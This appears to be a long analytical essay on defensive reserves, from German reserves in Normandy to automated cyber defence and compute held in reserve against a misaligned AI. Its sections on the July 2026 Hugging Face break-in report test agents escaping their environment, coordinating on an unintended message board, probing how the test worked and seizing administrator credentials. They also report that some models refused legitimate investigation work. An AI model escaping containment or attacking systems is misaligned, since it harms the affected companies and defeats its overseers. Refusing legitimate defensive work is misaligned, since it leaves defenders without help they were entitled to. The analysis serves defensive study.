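Defenders can respond by moving at night, using minor roads and travelling in small groups, as part of the 12th SS did on its way to Caen. They can also keep stores and troops on both sides of a river that has few bridges. Each of these measures slows or divides the reserve, so a defender should estimate its response time assuming damaged roads and enemy air attack. Rommel did this, and the delays of 6 and 7 June support his estimate more strongly than his solution.

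### Drawing the reserve to the wrong place

The Allies also gave the Germans a reason not to send everything to Normandy. In a deception plan called Fortitude South, they invented an army group in south-east England under the American general George Patton. Dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents suggested that it would land near Calais. After the real landing began, the Allies had to persuade the Germans that a larger one was still to come.

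This agreed with what most German commanders already believed, since Calais is at the narrowest part of the Channel. Hitler, however, suddenly decided in March that Normandy and Brittany were likely targets, and in May the Germans sent a division and a parachute regiment to the Cotentin peninsula, in the west of Normandy. But Rommel and Rundstedt did not expect an attack there to be part of the main effort. On 5 May Rommel rejected a plan to move a whole corps from Brittany if the Allies landed in Normandy in force.

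On the evening of 6 June, German army intelligence noted that the Allies had used only a small part of their forces and suggested that another landing might follow near the narrows of the Channel. Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe*, a preliminary Canadian account based on German records, traces this belief through the next seven weeks. On 19 June Rommel still feared a second landing, and on 10 July his army group still did. The Germans did not stop expecting one until 27 July, when they began moving the infantry of the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Calais coast, to Normandy. The Americans broke through at Avranches four days later.

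The German hesitation was not foolish, given what the commanders believed. Suppose a reserve can save either the site under attack or a second site that the enemy may attack later, but cannot return in time to save both. Losing the first site costs A, losing the second costs B, and the chance of the second attack is p. Sending the reserve risks an expected loss of pB, while keeping it back loses A for certain. The defender should send it if

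pB < A.

If losing Calais would be twice as bad as losing Normandy, the reserve should go to Normandy unless a second landing, at Calais, is more likely than not. The Allies could therefore hold German troops near Calais, without landing anyone there, by making a second landing seem likely.

Better reconnaissance is the most direct way to counter a feint, but the Allies had largely closed off the air, the sea and the English coast to German observers. A defender can also send part of the reserve, or give the first site a garrison strong enough to hold until the defender knows whether the attack there is the main one. But each day of waiting usually reduces what the reserve can save there.

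*Normandy* says only that the battle might have gone differently if the forces near Calais had moved at once. That caution is sensible because deception cannot account for the whole delay. Many of the infantry divisions in the west had little transport, and Allied aircraft would have attacked them on the way.

### Striking many sites at once

Fear of several landings had already disrupted German plans before the Normandy invasion. In late 1943 the high command drew up a plan to move eight divisions from Norway, Denmark, Italy and the Balkans to France if the Allies landed there. The plan assumed one main attack. In January 1944 the Allies landed at Anzio in Italy, and General Alfred Jodl, the high command's head of operations, took this as the first of a series of attacks around the edges of Europe. In March the high command cancelled the plan and decided to order each move only when the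 need arose. In the first month after the Normandy landing, only one division came from those regions, and it went to the Channel coast.

The Germans had good reason to worry about several attacks at once. Suppose each of twenty sites needs one unit of defence if attacked, and each has a 10 percent chance of attack in any period, independently of the others. A shared reserve of five units is enough if no more than five attacks come together. The chance of this is

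P(at most 5) = sum over k from 0 to 5 of C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.989,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of twenty. Five units therefore meet every attack in about 98.9 percent of periods. A static defence would need twenty units to be certain of doing so.

Now suppose a single opponent plans all the attacks. It rests for two periods, strikes six sites chosen at random, and repeats. Each site still comes under attack in one period out of ten on average, but the reserve is one unit short for every strike, so the defender loses a site every third period. With independent attacks, the reserve fell short in only about one period in 89. The opponent could also keep the same average for each site by resting for nine periods and striking all twenty sites in the tenth, and the defender would then lose fifteen sites at once.

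Sharing a reserve saves resources only while the sites that share it do not need it at the same time. House fires in different districts mostly do not coincide, though a drought or a storm can cause many at once. An intelligent attacker has good reason to strike several sites at once, so the defender should size the reserve by the number of sites the attacker can strike together. Records of past attacks may be a poor guide to that number, because an attacker can strike sites independently for years before coordinating its attacks.

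If the attacker can strike at most six sites, a sixth reserve unit restores the defence, which then needs fourteen fewer units than posting one at every site. If the attacker can strike all twenty, the defender may be able to save more sites by making them hold out longer. Suppose a reserve unit takes one period to defeat an attack, including travel, and garrisons can hold each site for two periods. Five units can then save ten sites from attacks that start together, by defeating five attacks in the first period and five in the second. If this is not enough, the defender has to decide which sites to give up, preferably before the attack.

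### When dividing an attack pays

Guan and colleagues proved that an attacker in their network game gains nothing by dividing its force, while the attacker in the twenty-site example wins by striking six places at once. The results are consistent because Guan and colleagues assumed that dividing an attack also divides its strength, and that the defender need only match each part in proportion.

On the one-way ring where two defenders per attacker are enough, stopping three attacking robots takes six defenders whether or not the attackers split up. Suppose now that any attacking group requires at least four defenders, perhaps because it takes four robots to search a site. Stopping three attackers then takes six defenders if they stay together, eight if they split into a single attacker and a pair, and twelve if all three separate. The twenty-site example has such a minimum, because each attacked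 site needs a whole unit however weak the attack.

Attackers can also break the theorem's assumption of a fixed total force by copying an attack. An intruder with a program that works against one computer system may be able to run it against six similar systems with little extra effort, and each copy is as strong as the original. The total force is then six times as large, and a defender who must match each copy separately needs six times the force.

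Attackers, like defenders, often need a minimum force at each place. The Allies had hoped to land in southern France and Normandy at the same time, but they had too few landing craft and postponed the southern landing until August. Six small landings in different places would probably all have failed. Dividing an attack is worthwhile when the smallest useful attack needs fewer resources than the smallest adequate defence. In June 1944 the Allies could meet this condition only by threatening a landing, since a few double agents and some dummy boats could help to hold whole divisions in place.

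### Attacking the reserve or its command

Massing a reserve in one place makes it easier to direct but also gives the attacker a valuable target. Its headquarters may be even more valuable, because the troops cannot act together without it. On 10 June, British aircraft bombed Geyr's headquarters at La Caine while his staff was preparing an armoured counter-attack in Normandy. Allied codebreakers had located the headquarters from German radio messages. The raid wounded Geyr and killed his chief of staff and many other officers. The Army Headquarters Historical Section records that the headquarters did not resume operational duty until 28 June. Germany's main staff for directing tanks in the west was therefore out of action when the bridgehead was easiest to attack.

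A defender can hide its headquarters, limit radio use and keep a second staff ready to take over. It can also give local commanders authority to act without orders, so that losing headquarters does less harm. On 6 June, for example, the 716th Division ordered the highest level of alert on its own responsibility at 1:10 a.m., half an hour before the Seventh Army did. Delegating control of the reserve itself is riskier, because local commanders may each use their share on the nearest threat, as happened when the 21st Panzer Division first set off towards the paratroopers.

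The Germans had split their ten mobile divisions among three commands without giving local commanders much freedom to act. Rundstedt could only ask the air force and navy for help. Rommel's request for a single commander was therefore reasonable, even if his plan for the beaches was wrong. A single commander could have sent all the reserves to one place, although the Allies would then have had one headquarters to find and bomb.

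### Wearing the reserve out

A reserve can also fail because its units have not yet recovered from earlier calls. In the twenty-site example, every unit was ready again at the start of the next period. If each unit instead needs one further period to return and refit, five units can meet every attack in only about 85 percent of periods, even though the attacks are still independent.

False alarms add to the reserve's load. Suppose they are as common as real attacks, so each site has a 20 percent chance of calling for help in any period, and the defender cannot tell which calls are real. Even if units need no time to refit, five of them can answer every call in only about 80 percent of periods, and the defender needs eight to get back to 99 percent. If raising a false alarm takes far fewer resources than responding to one, the attacker can keep raising them for a long time.

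Checking alarms before responding reduces the load but lengthens the response time. Sending a small patrol first, or rotating units so that some always rest, may be a better compromise. A defender can also ignore minor attacks if it can recognise them as minor.

None of these replies works well when the earlier attacks are real and serious. In November 1943 Hitler ordered an end to moving troops from the west to the war against the Soviet Union. The following March, a Soviet offensive surrounded a German army, and he sent two SS panzer divisions from France to help, leaving the west for a time with only one fully mobile division. The two divisions received orders to return on 12 June, reached the Paris area on about 25 June, and attacked in Normandy on 29 June, more than three weeks after the landing.

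The German air force was in a worse position. It planned to send ten wings of fighters to France once the invasion began, but Allied bombers were attacking Germany almost every day, and it could not leave aircraft idle while it waited. German factories built 7,000 to 8,000 fighters in the three months before the invasion, but losses reduced the net gain to about 1,000. Pilots were scarcer than aircraft. Fuel shortages had cut their training from about 260 hours in 1942 to 110, and sometimes to 50. Accidents destroyed or damaged 656 aircraft in May 1944, nearly as many as the Allies did.

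None of the promised wings was in France on 6 June. About six came later, and many of their pilots got lost on the way because they did not know the country and could not read maps. Between 50 and 150 German aircraft attacked during the critical hours of the landing. To save more fighters for the invasion, the air force would have had to leave more of Germany's cities and factories undefended against raids that were already happening.

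## Answering computer attacks at machine speed

The German reserves in Normandy lost much of their time on the roads. Network defenders can disconnect a machine on another continent in about a second, so they spend most of their response time noticing the attack, working out what it is and deciding what to do. Software can do some of this without waiting for a person, which helps a great deal if people were causing the delay but very little if nobody had noticed the attack.

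### From detection to repair

Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to log in to a company's network at 3 a.m. and opens the payroll server. Monitoring programs on the company's computers automatically record logins, new programs and network connections, and compare them with known attacks and with each user's normal habits. They raise an alarm because the employee has never logged in at that hour or opened that server before.

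The next step is triage, or sorting alarms by how serious they look. A large company can receive thousands a day, and nearly all have harmless causes, such as an employee logging in from a hotel. Analysts used to check most of these by hand, but language models now do a growing share of this work. The company then has to decide how to respond. Companies often let software lock an account or block a file by itself, because staff can undo this in minutes, but they usually want a person to approve anything that would take a service that customers use offline.

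Containment stops the intruder from getting further. Software can do this within seconds of the decision by ending the intruder's session, locking the account and cutting the affected computers off from the rest of the network. Repair takes much longer because the team has to find every machine the intruder reached, every password it could have read and every hidden way back in. Software can wipe and reinstall a computer without help, but people usually decide which computers need it. Changing a password that dozens of programs rely on can also stop them all from working.

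### How fast intruders and defenders move

Security firms measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time it takes to get from the first compromised computer to others. This is a rough guide to how long the defender has to confine the intrusion to one machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the average was 65 percent faster than the previous year's, or about 40 percent less time.

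ReliaQuest, another security company, publishes times for both sides:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout | 48 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Fastest breakout | 27 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Fastest theft of data | 4 hours 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Containment with automation | as little as 3 minutes | 4 minutes on average |
| Containment by hand | 6.3 hours | up to 16 hours on average |

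The 2025 averages suggest that automated containment is fast enough and manual containment is not. Breakout takes 34 minutes on average and automated containment takes four, which leaves a defender half an hour to detect the intruder. But the fastest breakout took four minutes, so there was no time for detection. Intruders can also start taking data before breakout. Salivio mentions a CrowdStrike case in which this happened within four minutes of entry, so a defender can have less time than the breakout time suggests.

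Both companies sell the defences that these figures support. CrowdStrike's figures come from intrusions it observes. ReliaQuest's 2026 report draws on thousands of incidents that the company investigated during 2025 (Feminella and Keyes, 2026, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*), which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* describes as customer incidents. Customers who have automated their response probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more staff or better-organised networks, so automation may not account for the whole gap between four minutes and 16 hours.

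The comparison between years is also unreliable. For automated containment, ReliaQuest gave a best result in 2024 ("as little as" three minutes) but an average for 2025. The manual figure more than doubled in the same period, more likely because the customers or the method of counting changed than because people became so much slower.

A more serious problem is that containment time starts only when someone or something notices the intrusion. The best-known figures for the time before that come from M-Trends, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the report, gives a median of 14 days undetected in 2025, slightly more than in recent years but far less than the 146 days of 2015. Victims detected 52 percent of the breaches themselves and learned of another 34 percent from an outside party.

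If an intruder has been inside for 14 days, cutting containment from 16 hours to four minutes shortens the whole response by less than 5 percent. But Mandiant's figure should not be added to ReliaQuest's as if they described the same attacks. Companies tend to call in Mandiant after a serious breach, and seldom do so when software has locked the intruder out in four minutes. ReliaQuest's figures probably describe intrusions that set off an alarm early, when speed decides the result, while Mandiant's probably describe those that stay hidden for weeks.

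Briefly also reports that the time between one criminal group breaking in and a second taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that left a minor-looking alarm until the afternoon might once have had time to deal with it before the second, more dangerous group arrived.

### Absorbing floods of traffic

Defenders have had their clearest success against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker uses thousands or even millions of hijacked devices to concentrate more traffic on one website than any ordinary site can handle. In late 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, stopped an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, then the largest on public record. A business would need more than 3,000 connections of 10 gigabits per second to take in that much traffic.

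Cloudflare has data centres in more than 300 cities, and they all announce the same internet addresses, an arrangement called anycast. Routers send each packet of data to the centre they calculate to be nearest. Hijacked devices in Brazil therefore mostly reach a centre in Brazil, and devices in Vietnam mostly reach one in or near Vietnam, even if they are all attacking the same website in Germany. The routing splits the concentrated attack among many centres, and each centre discards the attack traffic it receives and passes the rest on.

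If the flood of 31.4 terabits per second had spread evenly over 300 centres, each would have received about 0.1 terabits per second. Cloudflare's total capacity was above 400 terabits per second, so the flood took up less than 8 percent of it. If a thousand customers each bought enough capacity to survive that flood on their own, they would need 31,400 terabits per second in total. They can share a much smaller amount because no known attacker can flood all of them at that strength at once.

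The filtering has to be automatic, since the attack lasted only 35 seconds. Software in each centre samples the incoming packets and looks for features that the attack packets share, and the centre's machines then drop everything that matches. Traffic for every customer already passes through the shared centres, so the provider doesn't have to move capacity to the threatened website or know beforehand which website the attacker will choose.

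This works less well when the hijacked devices are close together. In October 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) included so many devices belonging to customers of large American internet providers that its outgoing floods were slowing other customers' connections. The congestion occurred before the traffic reached any company that could filter it. Requests that look like those of real visitors are also harder to drop, and each one uses some of the website's computing power.

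Floods are also an unusually favourable case for the defender because they do little lasting damage. A website works again when the flood stops, so if a defence needs half a minute to take effect, the site has usually lost only half a minute of service. But if a thief copies a customer database in six minutes, a defence that takes effect in the seventh is too late to prevent most of the harm.

### Finding and repairing flaws by machine

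A defender can also remove the flaw that an attacker would use. The best controlled evidence that software can do this alone comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, seven teams entered programs that had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew what there was to find. Teams earned points for each flaw they demonstrated and more points for each patch that worked, and they lost points for slow or inaccurate submissions.

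The seven programs examined about 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152.

Sending a reserve to one site in the earlier examples left another site weaker, but a software company can send the same patch to every customer at once. The patch therefore protects against an attacker who copies one successful attack to many similar systems. However, the 45 minutes covers only writing the patch. The software's maintainers still have to check and release it, and each user has to install it, which can take weeks. The programs also left 11 of the 54 flaws they found unpatched, and the contest had no opponent trying to exploit a flaw before the patch was ready.

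Tests of automated network defenders include an opponent, usually a simulated one. In the CAGE Challenge, a contest series organised by defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, a program defends a small imaginary network. In the second contest, in 2022, the program could examine machines, remove an intruder's software, set up decoys or restore a machine completely. It lost 1 point for each restoration, because restoring a machine interrupts work. It also lost 0.1 points per turn while the intruder controlled an ordinary user's computer, 1 point per turn while the intruder controlled an important server, and 10 points whenever the intruder disrupted the most important server.

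Under these rules, restoring a server breaks even after one turn, while restoring a user's computer takes ten. A good program therefore shouldn't immediately restore a suspicious laptop unless the laptop gives the intruder a route to something more valuable. Entrants trained programs to make these choices by trial and error over many simulated attacks. Several of the strongest programs relied heavily on decoys, which used up the intruder's turns.

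These contests show that software can learn to weigh the harm done by a response against the harm done by the attack. They are weak evidence about real networks, because the intruder followed one of a few fixed scripts and the network had only about a dozen machines. A program trained against those scripts may do badly against an intruder that changes its behaviour when a move fails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

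In July 2026 AI agents that kept changing their methods attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and looked for information about how the test worked. A report published by the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board that OpenAI had not intended them to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

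The agents began to break in on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to that Saturday, the busiest day. At 22:43 UTC that evening, according to noze, the agents obtained a credential that gave them administrator rights over several internal groups of servers. The security team cut their network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days and had held administrator rights for almost 40 hours.

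The company's security tools had raised alarms during this time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that defences had automatically blocked numerous attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. Writing for the training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee says many early probes looked too minor to pass on to a person. According to noze, the warnings were not connected with one another or given a high enough priority during the attack.

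Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is more positive about the detection, and credits the language models that sort the company's security alarms with connecting the signals and exposing the break-in. Both accounts can be true, because the models did find the intrusion, but only after the agents had spread. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day, so the weekend probably lengthened the delay. The Swiss Air Force had a similar gap in 2014, when it did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

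The number of agents also made the attack hard to recognise. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the successful ones were hidden among them. The agents worked from temporary environments that each started from nothing, and they rebuilt their tools every time, so shutting down one environment achieved little. Hugging Face had to take away the network access and working credentials that all the agents needed.

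The defenders caused only part of the attack's decline. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut them off, but could not establish why. If those runs had continued, the security team might have faced a much larger attack on the Monday.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the attack, running language models over the whole log to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials that the agents had touched. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The list mattered for containment, because a team can replace only the credentials it knows about. noze reports that a simple search of the logs had found a quarter of the exposed secrets, and that the team found the rest only after decoding the agents' disguised messages.

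The models the team tried first refused much of this work. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, whose safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A company that plans to answer attacks with AI therefore needs to test beforehand whether its models will do the work, and to keep a substitute ready.

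The team's repairs went well beyond the machines that the agents had certainly reached. The team closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee explains that the agents had left pieces of code from their test all over the system, and the responders could not tell these from real hidden tools, so rebuilding was safer than checking each piece. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists the parts of the response that worked: the mass replacement of credentials, replacing servers instead of repairing them, and the AI-assisted timeline.

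The losses were small for such a deep intrusion. The agents read five datasets of solutions to security exercises and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and datasets. Some of this was due to the agents' restraint. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who investigated, said in a comment quoted by Forlini that the agents had issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a trial run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. A criminal gang with the same 40 hours of access could have encrypted or deleted a great deal.

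### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The main source for this is the company's account, because its response fell outside the METR inquiry. According to OpenAI, around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a security test and found that the agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

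A second alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service for distributing software packages. This time responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials, and blocked the flaws the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, with the same kind of agent working in much the same environment. By 8 July agents were reaching the internet through the same service, using a different flaw that nobody had known about.

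The third alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. Agents in a different test had found keys that earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. In the first hours of that day, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

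OpenAI began a complete rebuild of the affected systems. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of experimental models, and on 25 July it stopped training the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. Containing the models had therefore taken nine days, compared with hours for the accounts and programs.

Faster software would not have changed the outcome on 27 June. People had investigated the alarm and correctly identified the source, but decided to let the test continue. They did not know what the other team had seen in May, and OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board by early July. The French headquarters made a similar mistake with the reports from the Ardennes in 1940.

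### When the defence causes the damage

Automated defences can also do harm at machine speed. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to the detection rules in CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Roughly 99 percent of the computers were running again after about ten days.

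The update was routine, and no attack was under way. CrowdStrike sent such rules out quickly and to all customers at once because new attacks spread quickly. Releasing them to a small group first would have revealed the fault, but everyone else would have waited a little longer for the new rules. The company has since started releasing them in stages.

Cloudflare made a comparable mistake on 5 December 2025, while it was changing its filters to protect customers from a serious flaw that researchers had just disclosed in software many websites use. One of the changes went through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. The change caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic, and engineers took about 25 minutes to reverse it. Cloudflare's wide reach lets it absorb floods, but it also meant that one bad setting could affect a large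 part of the web.

Attackers can also provoke a harmful response. If a system locks any account after five wrong passwords, someone who wants to keep employees out can type five wrong passwords for each of them. This resembles the feints that drew reserves to the wrong place but takes less effort, and it works best against defences that always respond in the same way.

### Whether a person should approve the response

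The choice between acting at once and waiting for a person depends on how reliable the alarm is and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the extra loss from a real attack while a person decides, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is better when

(1 − p)C > pL.

Suppose only one alarm in a hundred is real, and a delay lets a real intruder do $100,000 of extra damage. Waiting then costs an average of $1,000 per alarm. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake might cost $50 in lost work, so the software should disconnect it immediately. Disconnecting a busy server by mistake might cost $5,000. Acting at once would waste an average of $4,950 per alarm, so it would be better to ask someone first.

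More reliable alarms can reverse that answer. If nine alarms in ten are real, acting at once on the server wastes only $500 on average, while waiting costs $90,000. Defenders can get such alarms by planting false credentials and dummy servers that no employee has any reason to touch. Lee recommends using many of these decoys against AI agents, which cannot easily tell them from the real thing. Decoys also slow intruders down, though an intruder who learns to recognise them could avoid them.

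The strongest reason to keep a person in charge is that people can have information that the software lacks. An engineer may know that the strange traffic comes from a planned test, or that disconnecting a certain server would stop a hospital's pharmacy. Software also tends to repeat a mistake everywhere, while a person who approves each action has a chance to stop after the first few go wrong. This protection is weaker if the person has hundreds of requests to approve, since people then often start to agree to everything.

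However, a person who needs ten minutes to answer a call cannot stop a four-minute breakout, and people are asleep or away for much of the week. They can also make the wrong decision when they have enough time, as the OpenAI staff did on 27 June. Knowing that the activity came from a test helped mislead them, because it made a real danger look harmless.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by having people decide before the attack. It can let software lock accounts and isolate single machines at any hour, but require approval for steps that would interrupt customers or be hard to undo. For the most serious alarms, it can name someone who may shut down a system without consulting anyone else. The Cloud Security Alliance paper recommends that companies running AI agents grant this authority and name a person responsible for each agent. At OpenAI, a rule to end a test whenever an agent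 reached the internet without permission could have stopped the agents in May. It would also have ended some harmless tests, but OpenAI could have restarted them the next day.

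## Computing power as a reserve against an AI attacker

Software allowed to act within seconds still needs processors to run on, and the same processors can run many different programs. This suggests a defence against a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. AI systems working for people would hold most of the world's computing power and, when the misaligned AI attacked, would switch as much of it to defence as they needed. This requires fungible compute, or computing power that can move between tasks with little loss or delay.

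### Ninety units against ten

In this example, the world has 100 units of computing power, of which the defenders have 90 and a misaligned AI has 10. The defenders have twenty systems to protect, such as power grids, banks and hospital networks. We assume for now that the AI takes a system if it brings more computing power there than the defenders have there.

If the defenders spread their 90 units evenly, each of the 20 systems gets 4.5. The attacker can put all 10 units on any one of them and outmatch the defence by more than two to one. Even with 95 units against 5, the defenders would still lose, because each system would have only 4.75. To be safe everywhere against an attacker with 10 units, a static defence needs 200, twice what the two sides have combined.

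Moving 5.5 units, about 6 percent of the defenders' total, to the attacked system raises its defence to 10, which is just enough. If the units come equally from the other nineteen systems, each of them still has about 4.2. The defenders could instead keep 4.2 units at each system from the start and hold 6 in reserve. If the attacker then splits its force equally between two systems, it has 5 units against 4.2 at each, and the reserve has to supply only 1.6 units in total.

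There is some room for error. If defending a system took three times the attacker's computing power, the defenders would need 30 units there and would have to move 25.5 from other systems. If it took nine times the attacker's computing power, they would have to leave every other system with none.

Computing power can serve as a reserve only if the defenders can interrupt what their machines are doing, load a suitable model and give it access to the attacked system. The extra computing power must then improve the defence, and a person or an automated system must carry out the model's recommendations. All of this must happen before the damage is decisive.

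### Freeing the machines

AI companies already move machines between tasks. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of how it ran its V3 and R1 models in February 2025. All the machines in the service answered users' requests during the day, when demand was high, and at night DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training. Over one 24-hour period the service used an average of about 227 machines, each with eight processors, and a peak of 278. On average, about 18 percent of the peak number were free for other work, three times the share that the defenders in the example have to move.

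DeepSeek's case is easy, however, because a single company owned the machines, ran its own models on them, and knew roughly when demand would fall. If an attack had come at midday, every machine would have been busy, and DeepSeek could have freed some only by turning customers away or making them wait. Training is more natural to interrupt because nobody is waiting for an answer. A training run can save its progress, stop, and continue later, though one that stops without warning loses the work since its last save.

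Defenders will also accept interruptions more often when each one does less harm. An owner who loses a few minutes of training to each false alarm may tolerate many of them, but an owner whose customers lose service each time will want stronger evidence first, which takes time to gather.

### Loading a suitable model

A free machine is no use until it has the right model in memory. A large model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can take up 700 gigabytes. They load in 70 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, and in almost 12 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. If a thousand groups of machines all fetch the same weights from a central store that can send 100 gigabytes per second in total, they need nearly two hours. Keeping a copy on each group's own disks avoids the wait for the central store, but somebody has to put the copy there beforehand and keep it up to date.

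Seventy seconds is fast enough for most intrusions, but two hours is much too slow because intruders take about half an hour on average to spread from the first computer.

Defenders also need a model that will do the work, unlike the first ones Hugging Face tried after its break-in. Advance tests should include the parts of the task that look like an attack, since safeguards are most likely to block those.

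### Getting into the attacked system

Computing power in a distant data centre can help a hospital only if the model running there can read the hospital's network logs and change its settings. The model needs accounts, permissions and some knowledge of the network's layout. Without that knowledge, it resembles the German reserve divisions at Messines in 1917, which did not know the ground, while the intruder may have had weeks to learn the network.

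A company can have good reasons to refuse outside machines, as Hugging Face did when its log contained stolen credentials. If it refuses them, it can use only the computing power it already has, however much others offer.

Owners could instead give a trusted emergency team standing access. That saves time, but an attacker who steals the team's credentials can then enter all twenty systems. Credentials that work only after the owner declares an emergency would reduce the danger but add a step to the response.

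A third possibility is to enter computers without asking their owners. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would break into computers a rogue AI had taken over, in the same way the rogue AI did, and remove it. But owners who saw the program arrive would have trouble telling it from an attack, and might use their own defences against it.

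### How much extra computing power buys

The best measurements of what extra computing power adds in cybersecurity come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and nearly all of them concern attacks. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* on models that could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures the computing power used. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern, with no sign of a ceiling, in two longer simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

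If defence follows the same rule, a large advantage in computing power helps less than its size suggests. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, nine times the computing power, a little over three doublings, adds 17 points. Raising the defence of one system from 4.5 units to 10, which turned certain defeat into certain success in the simple example, adds about 6 points.

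Model quality can matter as much as the number of machines. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking tasks that models could complete four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened these tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For another recent model, the increase was from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. If performance rises smoothly between those budgets, the weaker model needs six to eight times as many tokens to match the best ones. An attacker with the better model could therefore offset most of a nine-to-one disadvantage in computing power.

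Defence may also gain less than attack from extra computing power. AISI found that extra computing power helped most where a model could check its own work. On HealthBench, a test that uses conversations about health, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. An attacker who tries a stolen password knows at once whether it works, but a defender who searches a network and finds no intruder cannot tell whether the search failed or there was no intruder. Defenders can check a patch more easily, by running the old attack against the new code. Extra machines are therefore likely to be more useful for repairing flaws than for finding intruders.

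### How many flaws there are to find

Even where computing power clearly helps, matching the attacker may not be enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a race between two sides looking for flaws in the same software. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defenders miss. If the software has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently, the attacker ends up on average with

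min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws, where A is the attacker's effort and D the defenders'.

Suppose each unit of computing power in the 90-to-10 example finds one flaw, and the attacker puts its 10 units on one system. The number of flaws the attacker can use then depends on how many the system had.

| Defenders' units at the system | Usable flaws if there are 10 | Usable flaws if there are 100 |
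|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 9.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 |

If the defenders move 5.5 units of computing power to a system with ten flaws, they find all of them. If the system has a hundred flaws, the same move leaves the attacker with nine, and it may need only one. Even moving all the computing power from every other system would leave the attacker with one flaw on average.

The two sides' searches may be less independent than this if they use similar models, which tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours the defenders. One patch can also protect all twenty systems if they use the same software. But defenders have to search before the attack, because if they start after the intruder has got in, they may fix the flaw it used while it is still inside.

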